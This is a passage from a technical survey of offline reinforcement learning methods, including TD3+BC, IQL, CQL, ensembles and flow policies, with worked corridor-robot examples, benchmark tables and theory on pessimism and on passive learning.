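Over 15 walking and running datasets with five runs each, TD3+BC's scores totaled 979, compared with 595 for imitation and 764 for conservative Q-learning. TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes, while conservative Q-learning took more than four hours. However, unlike policies trained with fresh data, the policies from all the offline methods examined did well on average but very badly in some episodes.

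TD3+BC penalises only the actor. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a separate penalty to the critic's target:

$$r + \gamma\left[\,Q(s',a') - \beta\,(a' - \hat{a}')^2\,\right]$$

where $a'$ is the actor's next action, $\hat{a}'$ is the recorded one and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. An inflated estimate for an unfamiliar action then has less effect on the values of earlier actions. Their algorithm, ReBRAC, also uses deeper networks and layer normalisation, along with larger training batches or a higher discount factor on some tasks.

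"Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning" tuned ReBRAC, TD3+BC and implicit Q-learning in the same way, then tested each with ten new random seeds. On six AntMaze datasets, ReBRAC averaged 76.8 and TD3+BC averaged 28.7. TD3+BC scored 0 on both datasets for the largest maze, while ReBRAC scored 60.4 and 54.4. The difference was smaller on 18 walking and running datasets, where ReBRAC averaged 81.2 and TD3+BC averaged 70.3. Because ReBRAC changes several things at once, these averages do not show how much of the gain comes from the second penalty.

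### Learning only from recorded actions

The methods above still use the critic's value estimates for actions that may not be in the data. Sarsa avoids this by using the recorded next action in its target, but it then learns the value of the behaviour policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced a way to estimate the value of the best recorded actions while evaluating only recorded ones.

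Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains a second function, $V(s)$, to summarise the Q-values of the actions recorded in a state. An ordinary squared error would make $V$ their average. IQL weights the errors unequally:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} \tau\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))^2 & \text{if } Q(s,a) \ge V(s) \\ (1-\tau)\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))^2 & \text{if } Q(s,a) < V(s) \end{cases}$$

The value of $V$ that minimises this loss is called an expectile. If $\tau$ is above 0.5, the loss is larger when $V$ is below an action's value than when it is above it by the same amount, so $V$ moves up toward the value of the best recorded action.

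Suppose the older robot's log contains the dock (worth 5) one time in ten and the side door (worth 3) nine times in ten. With $\tau = 0.9$, the upward pull on $V$ is proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 × (5 − $V$) and the downward pull to 0.1 × 0.9 × ($V$ − 3). The two pulls are equal when $V = 4$, so the target for turning left is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

| Expectile parameter $\tau$ | $V$ in the corridor | Value of turning left |
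|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.20 | 3.88 |
| 0.7 | 3.41 | 4.07 |
| 0.9 | 4.00 | 4.60 |
| 0.99 | 4.83 | 5.35 |

The first row is the Sarsa result, where the robot turns right for 4. When $\tau$ is 0.7 or higher, it turns left. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the value of turning left approaches 5.5, which is correct for a robot that always goes to the dock. If the log had no trips to the dock, $V$ would be 3 for every $\tau$.

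IQL trains the Q-function with squared error toward the target $r + \gamma V(s')$, which averages over random outcomes. It then applies the expectile only across actions. Applying the expectile to outcomes as well would overvalue actions that sometimes have lucky results. For example, if an action earns 10 or 0 with equal probability, its average is 5, but the expectile of its outcomes with $\tau = 0.9$ is 9.

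Afterwards, IQL trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{\beta(Q - V)}$. How a method turns its critic into a policy can matter as much as the critic. In the corridor with $\tau = 0.9$, the critic correctly values the dock at 1 above $V$ and the side door at 1 below. With $\beta = 1$, the new robot still goes to the dock only 45% of the time, compared with 98% when $\beta = 3$.

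A typical $\tau$ is 0.7 (*From Suboptimal to Optimal*, 2026), and a higher $\tau$ is riskier. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *ACTIVE* that $V$ can fit early errors in the Q-function and pass them from state to state. Value estimates can then become far too high even though the method never evaluates an unseen action. When the researchers made a close relative of IQL aim near the maximum without extra stabilisers, training diverged on a maze dataset. Their remedy is to train several versions of $V$ and use the smallest estimate in the target.

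### Flow and diffusion policies

Many actors output one preferred action, sometimes with random noise added, which can be a poor way to imitate varied data. Suppose half of the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left (action −1) and half on the right (action 1). The action with the smallest average squared distance from the data is 0, which would steer the car into the obstacle, and TD3+BC's penalty would pull the actor toward it.

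Flow and diffusion policies can imitate both groups. To train a flow policy, one mixes a recorded action $a$ with random noise $x_0$ to get $(1-t)x_0 + ta$, where $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A network then learns to predict the direction $a - x_0$. To act, the policy starts from new noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps. Some starting points lead to −1 and others to 1. Diffusion policies also turn noise into actions gradually.

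The simplest way to combine such a policy with a critic is best-of-N selection, which did well with 16 candidates in Zhou and colleagues' tests. It works like BCQ with $N$ candidates and no shifts. This limits how far the agent can stray, because selection can raise an action's probability at most $N$-fold. If the imitator proposes an absurd action once in a million draws, the agent takes it at most 16 times in a million with $N = 16$. The same limit applies to good actions that are rare in the data. With 16 draws, the robot can choose the dock 81% of the time if the dock was one in ten of the logged choices, but only 1.6% of the time if it was one in a thousand.

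*Flow Q-Learning* (2025) avoids the repeated draws and small steps when the agent acts. Its method, FQL, trains a flow policy purely to imitate the data, then trains a second policy that produces an action in a single pass. As *GoldenStart* (2026) explains, this second policy maximises the critic's estimate while staying close to the flow policy's output:

$$\text{loss} = -Q(s, \mu(s,z)) + \alpha\,\lVert \mu(s,z) - a_{\text{flow}}(s,z) \rVert^2$$

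where $\mu$ is the one-pass policy, $z$ is the noise and $a_{\text{flow}}$ is the action that the flow policy makes from it. The penalty resembles TD3+BC's, but it pulls toward −1 for some noise and toward 1 for other noise, so the obstacle causes no trouble.

*Generative Value Classifier* (Swerdlow, Dong and Finn, 2026) keeps best-of-N selection but replaces the critic. The new critic learns how likely each recorded action is given a particular return, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate an action's expected return. If returns of 0 and 10 are equally likely in a state, and an action is three times as likely when the return is 10 as when it is 0, the action's value is 7.5. The recorded actions therefore help train the critic, which normally learns only from rewards and its own targets.

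*Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how the policy imitates the recorded actions. It builds on DriftQL, which trains a one-pass policy by pulling its proposed actions toward the recorded one and pushing them apart to keep them varied. In the paper's version, VRQL, proposed actions with low estimated values push the others away harder, which drives those others toward better regions. The critic's training stays the same.

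### How the methods compare

Most of this newer work uses OGBench, a 2025 benchmark with harder tasks than D4RL. Its usual set has 50 tasks in ten groups of five, in which simulated robots walk through mazes, play soccer, move cubes or solve button puzzles. According to *Q-Flow* (2026), the reward at each step is usually minus the number of unfinished subtasks. The score is the percentage of episodes in which the robot succeeds.

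Hao and colleagues compared VRQL with earlier methods on these 50 tasks and on six AntMaze datasets from D4RL. They ran VRQL with five random seeds per task and took the other scores from earlier papers. In the table, IDQL selects the best of several actions from a diffusion policy, and Q-Flow uses the critic to guide a flow policy. The OGBench column shows the average of the ten group scores.

| Method | OGBench (50 tasks) | Two-cube tasks only (5) | D4RL AntMaze (6 datasets) |
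|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 23 | 6 | 57 |
| IDQL | 23 | 15 | 79 |
| FQL | 44 | 29 | 84 |
| Q-Flow | 54 | 36 | 59 |
| DriftQL | 54 | 25 | 84 |
| VRQL | 66 | 58 | 90 |

The newer methods score much higher on OGBench, but not on every task. All six score 8% or less in the large humanoid maze. Also, a flexible policy is not always necessary. In *Flow Q-Learning*'s own tests, ReBRAC scored 81 on the large ant maze and FQL scored 79.

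Other papers use different tasks, so their averages can't be compared with these. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average of 68 for its one-pass flow policy and 47 for FQL on six OGBench tasks. *Behavior-Flow Q-Gradient Transport* (2026) uses 30 tasks, some of which involve four cubes and a dataset of 25 million transitions.

D4RL now separates methods less well, at least with its full datasets. Tarasov and colleagues already considered the walking and running scores saturated in 2023. *Quantile Q-Learning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports scores between 44 and 50 for six offline methods on data from a half-trained policy for HalfCheetah, a running robot. The differences are large again with little data, as in Yue and colleagues' tests on 1% of the transitions. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*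 (Cheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also reports that standard methods fail or degrade severely on some small datasets. To address this, Cheng, Hou and colleagues train the policy to match both the recorded actions and how those actions change from one step to the next.

The same method's score can vary more between papers than different methods' scores vary within one paper. On the Adroit dataset of human pen-handling, TD3+BC scored 10.0 in Gao and colleagues' table and 81.8 after Tarasov and colleagues tuned it. Plain imitation scored 99.7 in Gao and colleagues' table and 34.4 in Tarasov and colleagues'. Tuning usually involves testing policies in the simulator, which someone with only a fixed dataset may be unable to do.

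### When the data are poor

A policy kept close to poor data performs poorly. In Fujimoto and Gu's tests on HalfCheetah, TD3+BC scored 105.7 with data from an expert policy, 42.8 with data from a half-trained one and 10.2 with data from random actions. Conservative Q-learning, which does not directly penalise departures from the recorded actions, scored 21.7 on the random data. When Tarasov and colleagues tuned TD3+BC for each dataset, it scored 30.9 on the random data, about as high as any method in their comparison. The penalty therefore explains only part of the low score. Random actions also rarely produce a fast run to learn from.

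These methods can still improve on mixed data by joining the good parts of different trips, called stitching. If one recorded trip reaches a junction efficiently and another leaves it efficiently, a method that passes values back from state to state can combine them, even though no recorded trip did both. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without randomness, the value of the best policy limited to recorded actions lies between the best recorded return and the true optimum.

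A policy trained with neural networks may not even perform as well as the data. Gao and colleagues also tested seven methods on two tasks from NeoRL2, a benchmark meant to be closer to real applications. On a task with safety limits, the recorded trips scored 73.6 and all seven methods scored lower, ranging from 53.1 to 71.2, with conservative Q-learning the highest. On a rocket-landing task, the data scored 75.3 and four methods beat it, with a best score of 83.2.

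### Is the critic or the policy the bottleneck?

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024), Seohong Park and colleagues combined several ways of training a critic with several ways of extracting a policy from it, and varied the amount of data. The choice of extraction method often mattered more than the choice of critic training. Weighted imitation, as in IQL, made poor use of the critic, and following the critic's slope with an imitation penalty, as in TD3+BC, usually worked better. They also found that policies often failed because they met states unlike those in the data.

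Later results partly support this. IQL and IDQL both train their critics with expectile regression but extract their policies differently. They have the same average score on OGBench, but IQL scored 33 to IDQL's 1 in the medium humanoid maze and 7 to IDQL's 29 on the larger button puzzle. VRQL differs from DriftQL only in how its policy imitates the data, and it scored more than twice as high on the two-cube tasks, although the DriftQL score came from another paper.

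The critic can also limit a method's performance. Yang and colleagues trained a critic on recorded actions only, with inequality constraints in place of the usual targets, and matched FQL's average on OGBench with a simple policy that has one preferred action. On some tasks, reducing the critic's data lowered the performance of Zhou and colleagues' agents more than reducing the imitating policy's data did. The bottleneck probably varies by task, since a better policy cannot make up for a critic that ranks the available actions wrongly.

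## How can value estimates be made cautious about unfamiliar actions, and what does that guarantee?

Suppose one action earned an average of 0.9 over 4 trials and another earned 0.7 over 400. The first average is higher but much less reliable. If we subtract one over the square root of the number of trials from each, the first falls to 0.4 and the second to 0.65, so the second action now ranks higher.

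Pessimism means deliberately lowering value estimates where the data give little support, for example by subtracting a margin. Every action remains available, but the agent chooses an unfamiliar one only if its original estimate is much higher than the others. The unfamiliar action may really be better, and an agent that could keep experimenting might add the margin instead, because a few more trials would show whether it is. An agent with a fixed dataset can't run those trials to correct a wrong guess.

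*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a version for decisions with several steps. The algorithm works backward from the last step, estimates each action's value from the data, subtracts a penalty and passes the lowered value to the step before. The penalty is

$$\frac{C\,H \log(HSA/\delta)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the action appears in that state, $H$ the number of steps, $S$ and $A$ the numbers of states and actions, $\delta$ the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, and $C$ a constant. An action with no records gets the penalty for $n = 1$. These penalties are large. With 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions, $\delta = 0.05$ and $C = 1$, an action needs 128 records before its penalty drops below 10, which is the most that ten rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to.

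Counting also fails when states are camera images or joint angles, because almost every count would be 0 or 1. Deep learning methods therefore need a substitute for the count.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) compares the policy's actions with the recorded ones. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add two terms to the critic's usual loss:

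$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \mu}\left[Q(s,a)\right] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[Q(s,a)\right] \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\right]$$

Training minimizes this sum. The first term pushes down the values of actions drawn from $\mu$, which is usually close to the current policy. The second pushes up the values of actions in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The third is the ordinary squared gap between estimate and target, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the first two. The first two terms cancel where the policy chooses each action as often as it appears in the data.

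With a table, we can solve for the minimum. If $\beta(a|s)$ is the share of action $a$ among the records for state $s$, then

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

In the delivery robot's corridor, the dock is worth 5 and makes up one in ten of the recorded choices, while the side door is worth 3 and makes up the rest. Suppose the new policy picks each half the time and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The dock is five times as common under the policy as in the data, so its estimate drops by 0.1 × (5 − 1), to 4.6. The side door is less common under the policy than in the data, so its estimate rises slightly, to 3.04.

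If the log contains no trips to the dock, no squared error keeps the dock's value from falling. In a table, the value would fall without limit for as long as the policy kept choosing the dock, so an initial entry of 20 no longer makes the robot go left. In a neural network, the dock shares weights with recorded actions, which limits the fall.

The most common version of CQL replaces the first expectation with $\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, a smooth version of the maximum. The downward push on each action is then proportional to $e^{Q}$. With estimates of 20 for the dock and 3 for the side door, nearly all of the push is on the dock. When actions have many dimensions, sampling gives a noisy estimate of this sum, and Kumar and colleagues found it more stable to weight the actions by the previous policy as well as by $e^{Q}$. Adding either version to a standard algorithm takes fewer than 20 lines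 of code.

### What the lower bound covers

Without the second term, and with a large enough $\alpha$, CQL's estimate for every action in the recorded states is at or below its true value. Adding the second term makes the estimates less pessimistic but weakens the guarantee, which then covers only the policy's average value in each state. Kumar and colleagues' theorem measures the policy's departure from the data by

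$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, and $\mu$ equals $\pi$. The learned value of a state is then at most the true value, minus $\alpha$ times the discounted sum of $D$ over the states that the policy goes on to visit, plus an allowance for sampling error. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies $D$ as a standard measure of distance between distributions, the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence.

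For the robot that picks each option half the time, $D$ is 1.78. Its true average value in the corridor is 4, and CQL's estimate is 3.82, which is lower by 0.1 × 1.78. But the side door's own estimate, 3.04, is above its true value of 3, which is consistent with the theorem.

The guarantee also depends on $\alpha$ being large enough to outweigh the sampling error. The required $\alpha$ shrinks as data accumulate but grows as the policy approaches the behaviour policy, because $D$ then approaches 0. A more serious limitation is that the main proof assumes, for simplicity, that every action has a nonzero probability in every recorded state, which excludes the actions missing from the data that make caution necessary. Kumar and colleagues extend the result from tables to linear approximators and to an idealised model of neural networks.

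A lower bound can also be too low to be useful. In *Imagination-Limited Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tracked CQL's average value estimates on nine D4RL datasets for three simulated robots. The estimates stayed well below the highest returns in the data. This suggests heavy underestimation but does not measure it exactly, because a policy may be unable to match the highest recorded return from every state.

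### Taking the lowest of many critics

Disagreement among critics is another substitute for counting. TD3 and SAC already use the smaller of two critics' estimates. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) raised the number of critics in SAC from two to $N$ and used the lowest estimate, both in the targets and to train the actor. They call the result SAC-N.

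If the critics' estimates for an action follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest of them is on average

$$m - c_N\,\sigma$$

where $c_N$ is 0.56 for 2 critics, 1.54 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 3.04 for 500. All the critics fit the same recorded transitions, so they mostly agree on recorded actions, and the penalty falls mainly on unfamiliar ones. An and colleagues checked this with ten critics on data from a half-trained HalfCheetah policy. Throughout training, random actions received a much larger penalty than recorded ones, and adding critics widened the difference. With enough critics, SAC-N beat CQL by a large margin on this dataset and on a similar one for Hopper.

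SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics on the Hopper datasets, including 500 on the one from a half-trained policy, but five or fewer on some datasets that contain a policy's training history. A likely reason for the large numbers is that $c_N$ grows slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ according to *UNIQ* (2026). Going from 10 critics to 500 only doubles the penalty.

An and colleagues traced the problem to critics whose estimates slope the same way. Suppose all the critics correctly value a recorded action at 1, and their average estimate rises to 1.4 at an unfamiliar action. To bring the lowest estimate there below 1, 500 critics need a standard deviation of 0.13 and ten critics need 0.26, so in this example doubling the spread of ten critics' slopes lowers the minimum about as much as adding 490 critics.

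Their second algorithm, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), adds a training term that makes the critics' slopes point in different directions. Ideally the term would increase disagreement in the direction where the critics agree most, but finding that direction takes a lot of computation, so EDAC increases the total disagreement over all directions instead. This cut the number of critics to as little as a tenth, and EDAC used 50 on the Hopper datasets.

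Other changes reduce the number of critics needed. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) uses larger training batches and leaves out the diversity term. ReBRAC uses only two critics and, according to *UNIQ*, can match or beat EDAC when well tuned.

Zhang and colleagues compute a cautious value by taking the average of two critics and subtracting a penalty equal to half the gap between them. They then move the policy's proposed action a short step in the direction that raises this cautious value fastest. The training target uses the shifted action but does not subtract the penalty from its value. They shrink the step to zero during training, reasoning that a better policy needs less caution.

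All these methods fail if the critics share an error, as the two straight lines fitted to overlapping data did.

### What pessimism guarantees

For a single decision, we can prove the basic guarantee in a few lines. Let $Q(a)$ be the true value of an action, $\hat{Q}(a)$ its estimate and $\Gamma(a)$ a penalty at least as large as the estimate's error. The agent picks the action $\hat{a}$ with the highest $\hat{Q}(a) - \Gamma(a)$. For any other action $b$,

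$$Q(\hat{a}) \;\ge\; \hat{Q}(\hat{a}) - \Gamma(\hat{a}) \;\ge\; \hat{Q}(b) - \Gamma(b) \;\ge\; Q(b) - 2\,\Gamma(b)$$

The first and last steps hold because no error exceeds its penalty, and the middle step holds because the agent preferred $\hat{a}$. The agent therefore loses at most $2\,\Gamma(b)$ by choosing $\hat{a}$ instead of $b$. This bound depends only on the uncertainty about $b$, even if the estimates for many other actions are far off.

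Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this to decisions with $H$ steps. For any policy $\pi$ that we might compare with the learned policy $\hat{\pi}$,

$$V^{\pi} - V^{\hat{\pi}} \;\le\; 2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

The sum covers only the states and actions that $\pi$ would reach, so the guarantee holds even if the log contains no data on any others. If a good policy takes ten steps and the penalty at each is 0.1, the learned policy falls short of it by at most 2.

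Theorists call this requirement single-policy coverage because the data need to cover only the states and actions that one good policy reaches. A common measure is the largest ratio between how often that policy reaches a state-action pair and how often the pair appears in the data. For a robot that always goes to the dock, the ratio in the corridor is 10, because going to the dock makes up a tenth of the records there. Without pessimism, overestimating the value of one action anywhere can lead the agent to choose it, so the usual guarantees require data that cover every policy the agent might consider.

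Jin and colleagues also showed that in linear problems, where rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features, no algorithm can do better by more than a factor that depends on the number of features and steps. The guarantee holds only if the penalty exceeds the error. Formulas for such penalties exist for tables and linear problems, but nobody has shown that disagreement among neural networks reliably provides a large enough penalty.

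### When good coverage is not enough

Two results show that offline learning can fail with any algorithm, even when the data is plentiful and varied and the approximator can represent the right answer.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, studied problems where a weighted sum of known features can represent every policy's value exactly and the data cover every feature direction well. They proved that even estimating the value of one given policy can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Errors can multiply as they pass backward through the steps. If each step multiplied an error by 1.5, twenty steps would enlarge it about 3,300-fold, and averaging away the increase would take about 11 million times as much data.

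Varied features don't guarantee that the data contain the states a policy will visit, but learning from a fixed dataset can be hard even when coverage is good. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) showed this under two assumptions: no policy reaches any state-action pair more than a fixed number of times as often as the data do, and the approximator can represent the true value function. Some problems still require a number of samples that grows with the number of states, or exponentially in other quantities. Function approximation is supposed to avoid this dependence on the number of states.

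These worst cases show that any general guarantee needs a further assumption, though typical robot or game data may be less difficult. A common assumption is that the approximator can represent every target that arises during training, as well as the final answer. The two-state example that diverged violates this assumption because its single weight can represent the true values of 0 but not two equal targets of 1.98.

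### The cost of too much caution

A value estimate can be safely low and still lead to a poor policy. In the corridor, the penalty on the dock increases each time CQL's policy shifts toward the dock. If this process settles, either the policy always goes to the dock or the two estimates are equal. The table shows where it settles for different values of $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Share of trips to the dock | Policy's true value | Critic's estimate |
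|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 5.00 | 4.10 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 4.40 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 28% | 3.56 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 12% | 3.24 | 3.20 |

The lower bound holds in every row. It is tightest in the last row, where the policy has barely improved on the older robot, which went to the dock on 10% of its trips. A policy's value is easy to estimate accurately when the policy stays this close to the data.

CQL's penalty also grows when good actions are rare in the data, as in a mixture of expert and random behavior. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested CQL on two such mixtures, one for a walking robot and one for a running robot, and found that its performance fell as the share of random data rose. Having fewer expert examples probably explains part of the drop.

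Chen and Chen (2025), in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also argue that strengthening their own, milder penalty widens the gap between learned and true values and eventually harms the policy. The right strength is hard to choose in practice because small changes in $\alpha$ can change CQL's scores a lot.

### Milder corrections

Mao and colleagues object that methods such as implicit Q-learning do not use the critic's ability to generalise to unseen actions. Their method, doubly mild generalization (DMG), estimates the next state's value by giving weight $\lambda$ to the value of the policy's action, which may lie slightly outside the data, and weight $1-\lambda$ to the value of the best recorded actions.

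The mixture would help in the earlier loop, where the estimates grew without limit because an unseen action always looked 2% better than the recorded one. With $\lambda = 0.25$, only a quarter of that excess, or 0.5%, enters the target. The estimate no longer diverges, but it is still nearly twice the correct value.

Mao and colleagues prove that if the critic generalises correctly close to the data, DMG does at least as well as the best policy limited to recorded actions. They also say that DMG may be too cautious when the critic generalises well across all actions.

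Liu and colleagues instead estimate the value of an unfamiliar action and cap the estimate. Their method, ILQ (imagination-limited Q-learning), trains a model of the environment to predict the reward and next state after such an action, then uses them to compute an imagined value. The action's target is the smaller of this imagined value and the highest value among actions typical of the data in that state. If the log has no trips to the dock and the dock's imagined value is 20, the cap reduces the target to 3, the value of the side door. An imagined value of 1 would stay at 1, whereas CQL might push it much lower. But a correct imagined value of 5 would also be reduced to 3, so the robot would still undervalue turning left.

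The ceiling is usually necessary. Without it, performance improved on one HalfCheetah dataset, but on a Hopper dataset some policies collapsed completely. Using the ceiling without the imagined value lowered performance and made it unstable on the two datasets that Liu and colleagues show.

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) introduces CPQL, which keeps CQL's penalty but changes the target. CPQL follows the recorded trip for up to five steps and adds up its rewards, blending in the critic's estimates along the way. The result is the value of a mixed policy that follows the data's behavior with probability $\lambda$ and the learned policy otherwise. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the learned policy always goes to the dock. The mixed policy goes there 55% of the time, so turning left is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.1 = 4.69, compared with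 5.5 under the learned policy alone.

That is a deliberate bias, but it makes the targets depend less on the critic's guesses, so a smaller penalty is enough. Kim and Oh prove that, apart from sampling error, the mixed policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy. In their tests on a walking robot, CPQL was much less sensitive to $\alpha$ than CQL. They warn that one-step targets may be better than longer ones when the recorded behaviour is poor.

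The next table shows published D4RL scores averaged over three robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The imitation and CQL scores come from Mao and colleagues.

| Method | Random data | Half-trained policy | Training history | Half-trained and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 2.6 | 56.4 | 27.7 | 70.8 |
| CQL | 10.2 | 57.8 | 72.0 | 96.4 |
| DMG | 18.0 | 82.6 | 81.0 | 105.3 |
| ILQ | 28.3 | 83.1 | 85.9 | 109.5 |
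| CPQL | 30.5 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 106.5 |

CQL barely beat imitation on data from a half-trained policy, which is also where the milder methods gained the most. This supports the objection to excess caution, but not conclusively, because each team tuned its own method and CQL's scores differ between papers. For HalfCheetah with data from half-trained and expert policies, Kim and Oh report a CQL score of 75.6, while Liu and colleagues report 91.6.

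### Fixed and adaptive caution

The studies above change several things at once. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, which varies only the strength of the caution and measures both overestimation and success. The critics predict a distribution of returns. In training, the algorithm draws several returns for each target and can weight each by $e^{-\eta y}$, so that higher returns count less. Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the caution, and $y$ is the return divided by the typical range of returns in the data. If two returns are equally likely and a full range apart, $\eta = 0.6$ cuts the weight of the higher one from 50% to 35%.

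An adaptive version sets $\eta$ separately for each target, in proportion to the disagreement between two critics and capped at 0.6. Li and colleagues compared these settings on one OGBench button puzzle, with eight training runs each. To measure overestimation, they moved recorded actions step by step toward random ones and compared the critics' predictions with the average return from 64 simulated trials. The table gives the overestimation as a fraction of the typical range of returns.

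| Caution | Overestimation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.380 | 0.490 |
| Fixed, $\eta = 0.1$ | 0.300 | 0.505 |
| Fixed, $\eta = 0.3$ | 0.220 | 0.455 |
| Fixed, $\eta = 0.6$ | 0.105 | 0.365 |
| Adaptive | 0.165 | 0.515 |

Stronger fixed caution steadily reduced overestimation, but the strongest setting also had the lowest success rate. The adaptive rule cut overestimation by more than half without this loss of success, possibly because it leaves estimates unchanged where the critics agree. In the same test, the critics' average disagreement was closely correlated with average prediction error, with a rank correlation of 0.94 over six distances from the data.

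The adaptive rule's gain in success, from 0.490 to 0.515, is well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.1. The drop to 0.365 is larger, about twice its standard error. Li and colleagues also tuned their method on this puzzle. Their convergence proof covers fixed values of $\eta$ but not the adaptive rule.

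## Which errors does fresh experience correct, and which does it leave?

An agent that keeps acting in its environment can correct some of its mistakes. If it overrates an action, it takes the action, receives less reward than expected and lowers the estimate. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this corrective feedback. It corrects overestimates far better than underestimates.

### Too high and too low

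Suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, and its step size is 0.5. It rates action A at 1.5, although A is worth 0.5, and it correctly rates B at 0.8. Trying A once lowers its estimate to 1.0, which is still the highest. A second try lowers it to 0.75, and the agent switches to B. The estimate for A stays 0.25 too high, but this no longer matters because the agent now takes the better action.

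Now suppose A is worth 1.0 and the agent rates it at 0.6. The agent takes B on every step and loses 0.2 each time. If it picks one of the two actions at random on 5% of steps, it tries A about once in 40 steps. The first try raises the estimate to 0.8, level with B, and the second to 0.9. The correction takes about 80 steps, compared with two for the overestimate. With random choices on only 0.1% of steps, it would take about 4,000.

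Underestimates are harder still to find when they lie several steps away. Say the delivery robot rates the dock at 2 instead of 5 and the side door correctly at 3. Turning left then looks worth only 3.7, so the robot turns right for 4. It tries the dock only if it turns left at random and then picks the dock at random, which happens about once in 1,600 trips if 5% of its choices are random. Which errors persist therefore depends on how the robot explores, and turning left more often doesn't help if it then always goes to the side door.

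### An agent that learns without acting

In Fujimoto and colleagues' concurrent experiment, one agent had already failed on a replay buffer that was good enough for the agent that filled it. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney developed this into a series of "tandem" experiments in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They took the idea from a 1963 study by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who coupled two kittens so that both saw the same scenes, and found that only the kitten that controlled their movement developed adequate vision.

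The tandem experiments pair two Double DQN agents with the same network design but different random starting weights. Both train on the same batches in the same order. The active agent's games fill the replay buffer. The passive agent plays only in tests, and those games are not stored.

Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally did much worse than the active one. Halfway through training, the two agents' greedy actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. Some of these differences are harmless because many moves in games like Pong don't affect the outcome. But the two networks' value estimates, which were fairly similar for the actions the active agent chose, were less similar for the other actions, for which there was little data.

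The passive network strongly overestimated some values in only about 12 of the 57 games, so the passive agent can fail without extreme values. If its network rates a rarely tried action slightly too high, the passive agent takes that action, and a few such moves can lead to states that the active agent seldom visits.

### What causes the passive agent to fail?

Bootstrapping was an obvious possible cause of the passive agent's poor performance, because the agent computes its targets from its own inaccurate value estimates. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues gave it the active agent's targets, so that both networks trained on identical inputs and targets. The passive network stopped overestimating relative to the active one, but it played only slightly better and still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games.

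In a second experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues removed the difference in starting weights by training an agent and then copying it. They froze the original, which kept playing to supply data, and continued training only the copy. The copy started with a good policy and learned from data generated by that same policy, but its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

The collapse also occurred when Ostrovski and colleagues trained the copy to predict the actual sum of rewards, with no bootstrapping and no maximum. Its predictions for the recorded actions became more accurate while its play got worse, because the harmful errors were in its predictions for actions that the frozen policy rarely took. This is the strongest evidence for their conclusion that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it. They attribute the failure to the network extrapolating from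 data that cover too few of the alternative actions.

They also varied the data and the training in the original design.

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| More random moves by the active agent (ε from 0.001 up to 0.1) | Performance closer to the active agent's |
| Game sometimes repeats the previous move | Little change |
| Passive agent's buffer of 2 or 4 million transitions instead of 1 million | Falls behind more slowly |
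| More updates on the same data | Worse performance |
| 10% to 20% of training data from its own play | Much smaller gap |
| 50% of training data from its own play | No gap |
| Training to match the active network's values for every action | Much smaller gap, and none in some games |

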